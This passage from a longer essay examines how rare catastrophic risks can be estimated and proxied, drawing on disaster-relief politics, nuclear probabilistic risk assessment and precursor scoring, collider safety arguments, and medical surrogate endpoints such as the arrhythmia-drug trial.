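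Disaster relief won votes, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on them. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Politicians seem to have noticed, since the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness over the two decades to 2004.

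Preparedness was nevertheless the better bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value like this:

1. In counties where preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1 percent higher, disaster damage was about 0.105 percent lower.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, which they counted as the three years before an election, so a 1 percent rise in spending everywhere would prevent about $49.4 million of it.
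3. That rise would cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saves about $7.37 in one cycle.
4. The benefits continue into later cycles but shrink as the works wear out. With 6 percent depreciation and 4 percent interest a year, the total comes to about $15.

The estimate is rough, since the margin of error on the first step alone means the one-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably do less good if officials had started with the most urgent projects. Researchers could make the estimate only because floods and storms are common enough to provide records from thousands of counties. A town cannot see the flood it avoided, but researchers can use those records to estimate how much damage such spending prevents. Voters gave no credit for the spending even though this evidence existed.

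Healy and Malhotra list several possible reasons why voters reward relief but not preparedness, including that voters cannot picture what would have happened otherwise. Their results don't single out that explanation. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals and ignored relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, even though anyone could see that work. So some of the difference may be due to who receives the money. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

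Voters may also care about prevention but never hear about it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Prevention kept its lead after people read arguments for the other side. Ballot measures to fund prevention also passed as often as other measures. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* makes a similar case and adds that legislators underestimate this support.

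These findings are compatible with the election results. Surveys and ballot measures both include an explanation of prevention for people to weigh, whereas most voters in an ordinary election have no idea what their county received for flood control. Awareness can also fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters put flood protection first, though the two questions differed slightly.

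The best-known dispute over whether precautions prevented a disaster is about the computer repairs made before the year 2000. Many older programs stored a year as two digits and so could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent, by common estimates, $300 billion or more worldwide on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date came. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries such as Italy and Russia had spent much less and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries depended less on old computer systems, and that late starters could install software that suppliers had already repaired.

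Both sides of the argument over the Y2K repairs had more evidence than the absence of a disaster. Programmers could set a test machine's clock forward to January 2000 to see whether an unrepaired program failed, and many programs failed. Some faults were also missed, including one in a Sheffield hospital computer that got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them mistaken estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. So there is little doubt that many of the repairs were necessary. It is much harder to say whether all of them were worth the money, because nobody tested what would have happened if companies had fixed only their most important systems and dealt with the rest as they broke.

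### Hidden failure

A project meant to reduce a rare risk can get plenty of credit and still do nothing to reduce it. People who work on AI safety have begun to call this "hidden failure". They divide a project's impact into adoption, meaning whether anyone uses the work, and effectiveness, meaning whether that use lowers the risk. A research group can easily track adoption by counting its readers, citations and grants, and change course if nobody is interested, but it has no such count for effectiveness.

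A group working without feedback can fail by choosing a problem that has little to do with the catastrophe, by finding a solution that would not work even if everyone adopted it, or by carrying out a good plan badly. In all three cases, its members might hear only praise, and they could even be making the danger worse. Kaufman had the same worry about theorems that mathematicians admire. Businesses face a milder version of this problem because customers usually stop paying for a product that doesn't benefit them, whereas people who fund work to prevent extinction can't tell whether it helps.

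The idea describes how a project could fail unnoticed, but it does not include an estimate of how many do. Such an estimate would be hard to get because unnoticed failures are hard to count. However, an outsider who understands the subject can often see that a project addresses the wrong problem, or that its solution has a gap, without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Organisations that rarely fail

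Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents, and they don't seem to drift. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, crews with an average age of around twenty launch and land jets on a short, crowded, moving deck, and much of the crew changes every year.

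They found that people trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings. Officers let the person who knew most about a problem take charge of it, whatever their rank, and did not punish people for reporting their own mistakes. In one well-known story, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson realised he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. He reported it, and the commander sent airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day the commander praised him at a ceremony on deck. NASA, by contrast, had counted a damaged seal as a success if it caused no accident.

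This is good evidence that people can work carefully even when accidents are rare. But these organisations get frequent feedback. A hundred aircraft may land on a carrier in a day, and a landing officer grades every landing. Controllers notice whenever two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, long before they would collide. Although disasters are rare, crews and controllers often see the small events that could lead to one, and they know how that would happen.

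The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view on the American nuclear forces in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He expected them to do well, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a miswired alarm gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan also found that military units had strong reasons to play such incidents down, so they often learned little from them. The lack of accidental detonations had made the system look more reliable than it was, both to outsiders and to many of the people who ran it.

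Some of these habits are easier than others to apply to a risk that can happen only once. People can reward those who admit mistakes, and they can rehearse. One rehearsal that takes few resources is Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. Kahneman and Klein both recommend it, because people find more faults in a plan when they assume it has failed. A premortem lists possible faults, but it doesn't show which of them are real.

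Learning from small errors is harder to copy, because it requires small errors that resemble the large one. Staff at a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses can count torn gloves and failed door seals, and they know how each could let a virus out. People who worry about a technology that nobody has built yet have to guess which small errors to look for. Even firefighters, who know how fire behaves, can face a similar difficulty. Kahneman and Klein mention a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, which firefighters have had no chance to learn about.

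## Can the chance of a disaster be worked out from its parts?

People who know how small failures can grow into a disaster can estimate the chance of that disaster, even if it has never occurred. They count how often each small failure happens and combine the counts. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. It can avoid the long waits that make rare events hard to measure, because pumps and switches fail often enough for engineers to keep statistics on them.

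Nuclear engineers did much of the early work. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials in the 1950s did not know enough to estimate how likely accidents were. Instead, they imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and judged whether the plant could withstand them. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a light-water reactor until 1975, when the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*.

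### From a fault to a melted core

A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the operators shut it down, so something must keep cooling it. If cooling stops for long enough, the fuel melts. Engineers estimate how often this will happen in five steps:

1. They list the initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside electricity, and use plant records to estimate how often each occurs.
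2. For each initiating event, they list the safety systems that have to respond.
3. They draw an event tree, a diagram that splits into two branches at each safety system, one where it works and one where it fails.
4. They estimate the chance of each failure. If a whole system has rarely failed, they break it down into valves, pumps and switches that have.
5. They multiply the numbers along each path through the tree, and add up the paths that end in a melted core.

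Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every ten years on average, and then depends on two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps. If each generator fails to start 1 percent of the time, the yearly chance of a melted core is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

People can check the numbers used to calculate this figure, though nobody could check the figure itself by watching the plant. Power companies record every loss of electricity, and a plant can test its generators every month. Multiplying the numbers is the weak point, because it assumes that the second generator is no more likely to fail when the first has failed.

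### One cause, two failures

Two generators in the same plant often have the same manufacturer, fuel supply and maintenance crew. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that a single cause, such as a bad batch of fuel, disables both. The chance that both fail is then 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 0.0011. Multiplying this by 0.1 power losses a year gives an annual risk of about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the original figure.

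Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is easy to miss because it barely changes how often each generator fails, which rises only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. The difference shows up when engineers look at the two generators together:

| In 10,000 losses of power | No shared cause | 0.1 percent chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators start | 9,801 | 9,791 |
| Only the first fails | 99 | 99 |
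| Only the second fails | 99 | 99 |
| Both fail | 1 | 11 |

With no shared cause, the first generator fails 100 times, and the second also fails in one of those cases. With the shared cause, the first fails 110 times, and the second also fails in 11 of those cases. When one generator fails, the other therefore fails about 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The backup is much less reliable than it seemed, and the plant is much closer to disaster than its engineers believed.

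Near misses can reveal a shared cause long before an accident does. If 500 such plants each tested both generators together once a month, they would run 6,000 tests a year. With a shared cause, both generators should fail in about seven of those tests, compared with fewer than one without it. Even with a shared cause, the accident itself would happen only about once in 18 years across all 500 plants. A single double failure would favour the shared cause by 11 to 1, whereas the extinction example needed 6,000 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

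The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists cases in which a single cause disabled several safety parts. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, tiny resin beads leaked from the water-treatment system into a storage tank and clogged the strainers of all the emergency feedwater pumps. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, both breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically stuck for the same mechanical reason. Operators shut it down by hand, and the same thing happened again within days.

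However, tests can detect only causes of failure that are present at the time. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. Monthly tests would have shown that the generators started reliably. But the same disaster made the generators necessary and disabled most of them, so neither multiplication in the simple example would have been valid.

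### Measurable stand-ins for a health goal

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC tried to decide how safe a reactor had to be. Its 1986 policy set two limits for people living near a plant. Their risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Accidents killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year then, so the first limit came to about 1 in 2 million a year.

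To compare a plant with these limits, engineers have to estimate how much radioactive material would escape after the core melted, where the wind would carry it and how many people would be able to leave. An NRC study of five plants included these off-site consequences, which took a large number of supporting reports. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, says most American assessments stop earlier because the full calculation is more complicated and takes more resources.

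Nuclear regulators use two stand-in measures of risk. Core damage frequency is how often an accident is expected to damage the fuel, and the NRC's benchmark is less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radiation is expected to escape before people nearby have had time to leave. The usual benchmark is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A reactor that meets the first benchmark also meets the second if its containment, the sealed building around the reactor, fails in at most one in ten core-damage accidents.

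Both are proxy goals with an unusually clear link to the outcome. Radiation from the core can hardly harm the neighbours unless it escapes the fuel and then the building. The chain also shows where a proxy is too strict. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. NRC staff found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits, and in 1993 the Commission let them stop trying to write one.

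The NRC does not treat these numbers as proof that a plant is safe. Its advisers warned in 1987 that the calculations were limited by uncertain data, poor understanding of some physical processes and "inevitable incompleteness". They also noted that the methods mostly described a plant's design rather than how well people ran it. In 1990 the Commission decided that the results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

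That caution has lasted. White (2024) recounts in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* that NRC staff later proposed requiring applicants under a new set of rules for advanced reactors to show that they met the health limits. The Commissioners rejected this and asked for a more flexible risk measure. White writes for an organisation that promotes advanced reactors and had argued against the staff's proposal.

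### Giving each near miss a score

Core damage is still too rare for a regulator to track from year to year. At the benchmark rate, the hundred or so reactors in the United States would have about one such accident in a century. The NRC therefore also looks at precursors, its term for events earlier in the chain that leads to core damage.

A committee that reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* recommended this in 1978, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme was meant mainly to measure the combined risk from all American plants over a given period.

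Analysts start with the reports that plants have to file when something goes wrong. They enter the failures into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. If a plant loses power, for example, and one of its two generators does not start, the result is the chance that the other would also have failed. If equipment was broken but was not needed, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage over the time it was out of service. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

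Browns Ferry in Alabama has the highest score on the NRC's list. In 1975 an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks there set fire to the cables, which disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 40 percent. Rancho Seco in California scored 30 percent in 1978, after an instrument failure misled the operators about how much water they had. The only significant precursor since 1996, which scored 0.6 percent, was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where inspectors found that leaking coolant had eaten away part of the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

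The shuttle managers treated near misses as successes, which is hard to do when a near miss has a score of 40 percent. Adding the scores also gives the number of accidents to expect. If a hundred events each had a 1 percent chance of ending in core damage, we would expect about one accident. The scores of the significant precursors from 1973 until the accident at Three Mile Island add up to about 0.9, and there was one accident. Those from 1980 to mid-2024 add up to only about 0.06, although more reactors were running and the period was seven times as long.

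This is good evidence that American reactors became safer. Luck could easily explain why no core has melted in the United States since 1979, but it is much less likely to explain why so few plants have come close. The totals are rough, though, because they leave out minor precursors and two events account for most of the earlier total. The scores also come from models, so if the models omit a route to disaster, analysts may give a low score to a plant that came very close.

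Recent changes are harder to interpret. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them in detail, and 10 events in all qualified as precursors. The ten years to 2024 produced 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Hunter found no significant upward trend and concluded that current oversight was still effective. But two of the 74 precursors account for about 65 percent of the total risk, so total risk depends heavily on whether one or two bad events happen. The lack of a trend in such figures is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

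Engineers can still use the count to decide where to look. Sixteen of the precursors in the three years to 2024 involved failed diesel generators, matching the highest three-year figure on record. A plant manager can act on that without knowing whether overall risk has risen.

### Five melted reactors

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that was right, there was only about a 3 percent chance that a light-water reactor would melt as early as one did at Three Mile Island. Chernobyl followed in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three reactors melted at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the observed rate depends on what one counts:

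| What counts as an event | Number by 2011 | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Each major accident with a core melt | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Each reactor that melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Those five, plus four partial melts in early French, Swiss and American reactors | 9 | 1 in 1,600 |

Other lists include even more of the early reactors. No power reactor has melted down since 2011, and total operating experience has grown to roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so each of these rates has fallen by more than a quarter.

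Whether the record refutes the estimates depends partly on whether we count accidents or melted reactors. If the true rate was 1 in 10,000, the NRC's later benchmark, the chance of three or more accidents by 2011 was about 18 percent, so the record would not be very surprising. At 1 in 20,000, the chance was about 4 percent. Counting five separate melts lowers these chances to about 1.6 percent and 0.1 percent, which makes both estimates look far worse. But that calculation treats the three Fukushima reactors as independent, although one tsunami disabled them all. Three is the better count for estimating how often accidents happen, and five is better for estimating the chance that a particular reactor will melt.

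People also disagree about which reactors belong in the count. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that became unstable at low power, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test. An American regulator might reasonably leave it out, along with all the reactor-years of similar plants. American reactors have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 39 percent. The American record is therefore consistent with the benchmark, but it is also consistent with a rate several times higher or lower.

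The full record of reactor accidents measures how often reactors fail in ways their designers had not allowed for. Engineers can also argue that old accidents no longer count because the industry has fixed their causes. American plants changed their training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and many plants added portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. But dropping each accident once its cause is fixed will always give a rate near zero, and that rate cannot measure how often unforeseen failures happen.

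People also disagree about what makes an accident serious. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but very little radiation escaped. At Fukushima nobody died promptly from radiation, yet more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. That loss would barely count under the NRC's two health limits.

The record roughly supports estimates of around 1 in 10,000. It can't support the much lower figures, below 1 in a million, that designers now give for some new reactors. If all the world's reactors had a risk that low, the expected wait for a meltdown would be more than 2,000 years. The accuracy of the designers' figures depends almost entirely on whether the calculation has left anything out.

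### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any calculated probability depends on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this truism into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The chance of a disaster is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance of disaster if a safety report's argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the matching product for the case where the argument is flawed. The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, because it cannot include the chance that its own reasoning is wrong.

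Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, a thousand times the report's figure. The reader's overall estimate would hardly change if the report had said one in a trillion.

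The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although they know that a patient's life may depend on the calculation.

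Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
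- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If a reactor's risk model overlooks a common cause of failure, the model is wrong. The possibility of such a mistake matters more when the original estimate is smaller. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an assessment has missed something that makes the true risk 1 in 1,000 a year. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 then rises by only about a tenth. But if a designer claims 1 in 10 million, the same doubt raises the figure about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 100,000.

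When the estimated chance of a disaster is already close to zero, nearly any correction will raise it, because there is almost no room below it. Ord and colleagues do accept the objection that, in general, a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the danger.

P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is harder to estimate. It may still be small, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion and most things that nobody has proved safe do not destroy the world. If the reader in the example had put this chance at one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer would have been two in a billion, and the possible flaw would hardly have mattered. The formula doesn't supply this number, but it shows that a very low estimate needs support from somewhere other than the argument that produced it.

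### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists had to estimate the chance of a disaster before they started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which smashes gold nuclei together. One worry was that it might create a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. For this to happen, such matter would have to be stable, some lumps of it would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. A lump would then have to survive slowing down and start to grow. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

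They also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic ray impacts. Dar and colleagues looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space instead, because strangelets from those might move slowly enough to end up inside new stars and destroy them. They used the number of exploding stars astronomers see to calculate that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years.

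Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that a risk of 2 in 100 million was much less reassuring than it sounded. With six billion people alive, it would amount to 120 expected deaths, and few governments would approve an experiment that they expected to kill 120 people. A second group, Busza and colleagues, had based their limits on the Moon's survival, and their most cautious limit allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

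Some of the physicists had also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their limit allowed about a 63 percent chance of destruction over that time. Busza and colleagues at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew such reassurances and said that the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. Kent accepted that this might be defensible, but objected that the government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the earlier version and that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked it to reconsider.

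Kent's figure of 120 deaths on average from the collider is based on an upper limit on the risk, which he stressed was not an estimate. The true risk could be zero. He argued that the evidence from nature could not show that the risk was acceptable, whatever one thought of the theory.

Kent also calculated that, to match the standards governments already apply to radiation, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in a million billion a year, even if future generations were given no weight. That is about two million times stricter than the limit from exploding stars, and any realistic chance that the argument is wrong would exceed it. A regulator who took both Kent's standard and the formula literally could probably never approve an experiment if someone had proposed a way it could end the world.

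Ord and colleagues deny that their method would forbid everything. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and since there is no reason to expect either, the two possibilities cancel out. This argument works for pencils, but it is less clear what to do about strangelets, because physicists can describe how they would cause a disaster but have good reasons to think it impossible.

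The safety argument for the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps. With just a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. It did turn out to have a gap. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the physicists who wrote the argument had not considered the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for it by using evidence on when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. If Thomas is right about what survivors can learn, the gap was less serious than they thought.

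The case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was stronger because it had several layers. The fear this time was that the machine would make a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued as follows:

1. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
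3. If they lost their charge as well, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each layer of the safety argument matters only if the ones before it fail. Ord and colleagues praised this design but thought the case incomplete. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and that the whole argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument that it was. A sceptic could reply that 0.15 percent is high for an event that would require several well-tested ideas to be wrong in a particular way. Nobody has frequency data that could settle the disagreement.

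### How to make a hidden flaw less likely

Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the chance of an undetected mistake. The first is to test a model of large disasters by comparing any predictions it makes about smaller, more frequent events with the record. Reactor engineers can do this with precursors such as double generator failures. If a model predicts one a year and plants report ten, the model is probably wrong. Collider physicists have no small strangelet accidents to count, but they can test the theories behind their arguments in other experiments.

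Other people should also repeat the calculations independently. This is a good way to catch slips such as the mixed-up units, but it is less likely to expose a wrong theory that everyone shares. Ord and colleagues also recommend dividing the experts into two teams, one to assess the risk and one to argue that the danger is real, and having them criticise each other's work. Kent wanted the participants to include experts with no stake in the experiment, and wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before anyone had built a machine and was eager to use it.

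The remaining remedy is a second argument that reaches the same conclusion in a different way. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and nothing in common, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance that both depend on the same false assumption, the chance that both are flawed is about a hundred times higher. Giddings and Mangano's layers have some protection against this, unlike an argument whose thirty steps must all be right, because the dense stars would still be there even if the theory of evaporating black holes were wrong.

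## What makes a proxy goal trustworthy?

A proxy goal helps only if reaching it lowers the real risk. Few proxies are tied to the outcome as closely as core damage in a reactor. The best evidence on how other proxies perform comes from medicine, because doctors use proxies routinely and patients recover or die soon enough for researchers to compare the proxies with the outcomes.

### Heart drugs that hit their target

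A trial of a heart drug may need thousands of patients and several years before there are enough deaths to show whether the drug saves lives. Researchers can save time by measuring something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, or tumour size in a cancer trial. They call this a surrogate endpoint.

Heart attack survivors who have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors used these extra beats as a surrogate endpoint when treating survivors. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths.

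The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) tested that expectation. Researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the proxy had already responded in everyone who took part. They randomly assigned 432 patients to encainide and 425 to a matching placebo, and another 323 to flecainide and 318 to its placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. These were the deaths after an average of 10 months:

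| Cause of death | On either drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant. The difference was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug.

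Other early measurements would not have warned the doctors. Both groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks, so the harm showed up only in the deaths. Doctors had started with a plausible explanation of how the drugs would help, but even after the trial nobody had confirmed how they had killed people.

### What a surrogate has to do

The statistician Ross Prentice had been working on a definition that explains what went wrong. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Two conditions do most of the work:

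1. The surrogate predicts the outcome, so that patients with different readings have different death rates.
2. Among patients with the same readings, the death rate does not depend on which treatment they received.

If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and x the treatment, the second condition is roughly:

P(T | S, x) = P(T | S)

Extra heartbeats met the first condition, since patients who had them died more often. They failed the second because the drugs also affected survival in some way that counting extra beats did not capture. Tumour size would fail the second condition too if a cancer drug shrank tumours but poisoned the patient.

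A surrogate that works for one treatment may not work for another. Prentice thought that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. People who borrow a proxy from a neighbouring field therefore have to check it again for their own intervention.

Even a sensible surrogate can be hard to define. Researchers who study breast cancer screening would like to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. They have to define "advanced" broadly enough that the cancers they leave out almost never kill, but narrowly enough that once a woman has an advanced cancer, her earlier screening makes no difference to her chances of survival.

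Later researchers have found these conditions too strict for everyday use. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main one a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and a checklist for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Testing the second condition also requires patients whose treatment, surrogate and outcome are all on record, so researchers must have waited for the deaths at least once. People working to prevent extinction cannot wait for the outcome. They can still use the second condition as a prompt to ask how their work might affect the risk other than through the proxy.

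### Combining several short-term measures

A treatment has fewer ways to bypass a surrogate if researchers measure several things at once. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to combine short-term measures into a single prediction of a long-term effect:

1. Researchers run an experiment and measure its effect on several short-term outcomes.
2. In a separate set of older records, they find out how those outcomes relate to the long-term one.
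3. They use that relationship to convert the short-term effects into a predicted long-term effect.

Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' mathematics scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in the older records, each extra point in mathematics went with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. The predicted increase in the chance of finishing school is then (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.3), or 2.6 percentage points.

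The prediction is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must assign the treatment at random, or in a way that researchers can correct for. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, which is Prentice's second condition. And the short-term measures must predict the outcome equally well in the experiment and in the older records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. A World Bank blog post gives an example where comparability might fail, pairing a job-training experiment in Guatemala with employment records from Mexico.

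Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, administrators had randomly chosen 4,405 people for the programme and 1,040 for a control group, and researchers had followed everyone for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. To see whether anyone could have known this sooner, Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results and used records of 13,725 people from three other counties to build the index. They compared it with a naive forecast, which simply assumes that the average effect so far will continue:

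| Months of data from Riverside | Naive forecast (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 36 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 72 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find, and its effect was large at first and then faded. The naive forecast missed the fading, while the index was nearly right after a year and a half. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which looks at how companies use such methods, calls naive forecasts of this kind "autosurrogates". They use the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure.

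This result is impressive but depends heavily on the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped the assumption that the programme worked only through the short-term measures, the 18-month data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 percentage points to a gain of 12.4. The comparability assumption also failed their own test, because people in Riverside did slightly worse than people elsewhere with the same short-term records, though the estimate still came out close. They could tell that 18 months of data were enough only because they had the nine-year results. With only nine months of data, they would have predicted 4.2 points and had no sign that the figure was a third too low.

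Other tests have given mixed results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates using actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that aimed for high revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. But across nine long-running trials in development economics, surrogate indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, perhaps because the short-term measures missed some of the ways the programmes helped.

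An index can also overstate long-term benefits. Customers who like a service tend to use it more and stay longer, so old records will exaggerate how much extra use makes people stay. A company could then redesign its service in a way that increases use but drives customers away. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how hidden causes, such as how much customers like the service, can produce it even if the treatment works entirely through the short-term measure.

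Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of employment records predicted the effects of many past training programmes, they would probably predict the effects of the next one. Such a library can cover common outcomes like employment, and perhaps rarer ones like laboratory infections, but not extinction, because each entry needs past cases in which somebody saw the outcome.

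### Fewer injuries and a bigger explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

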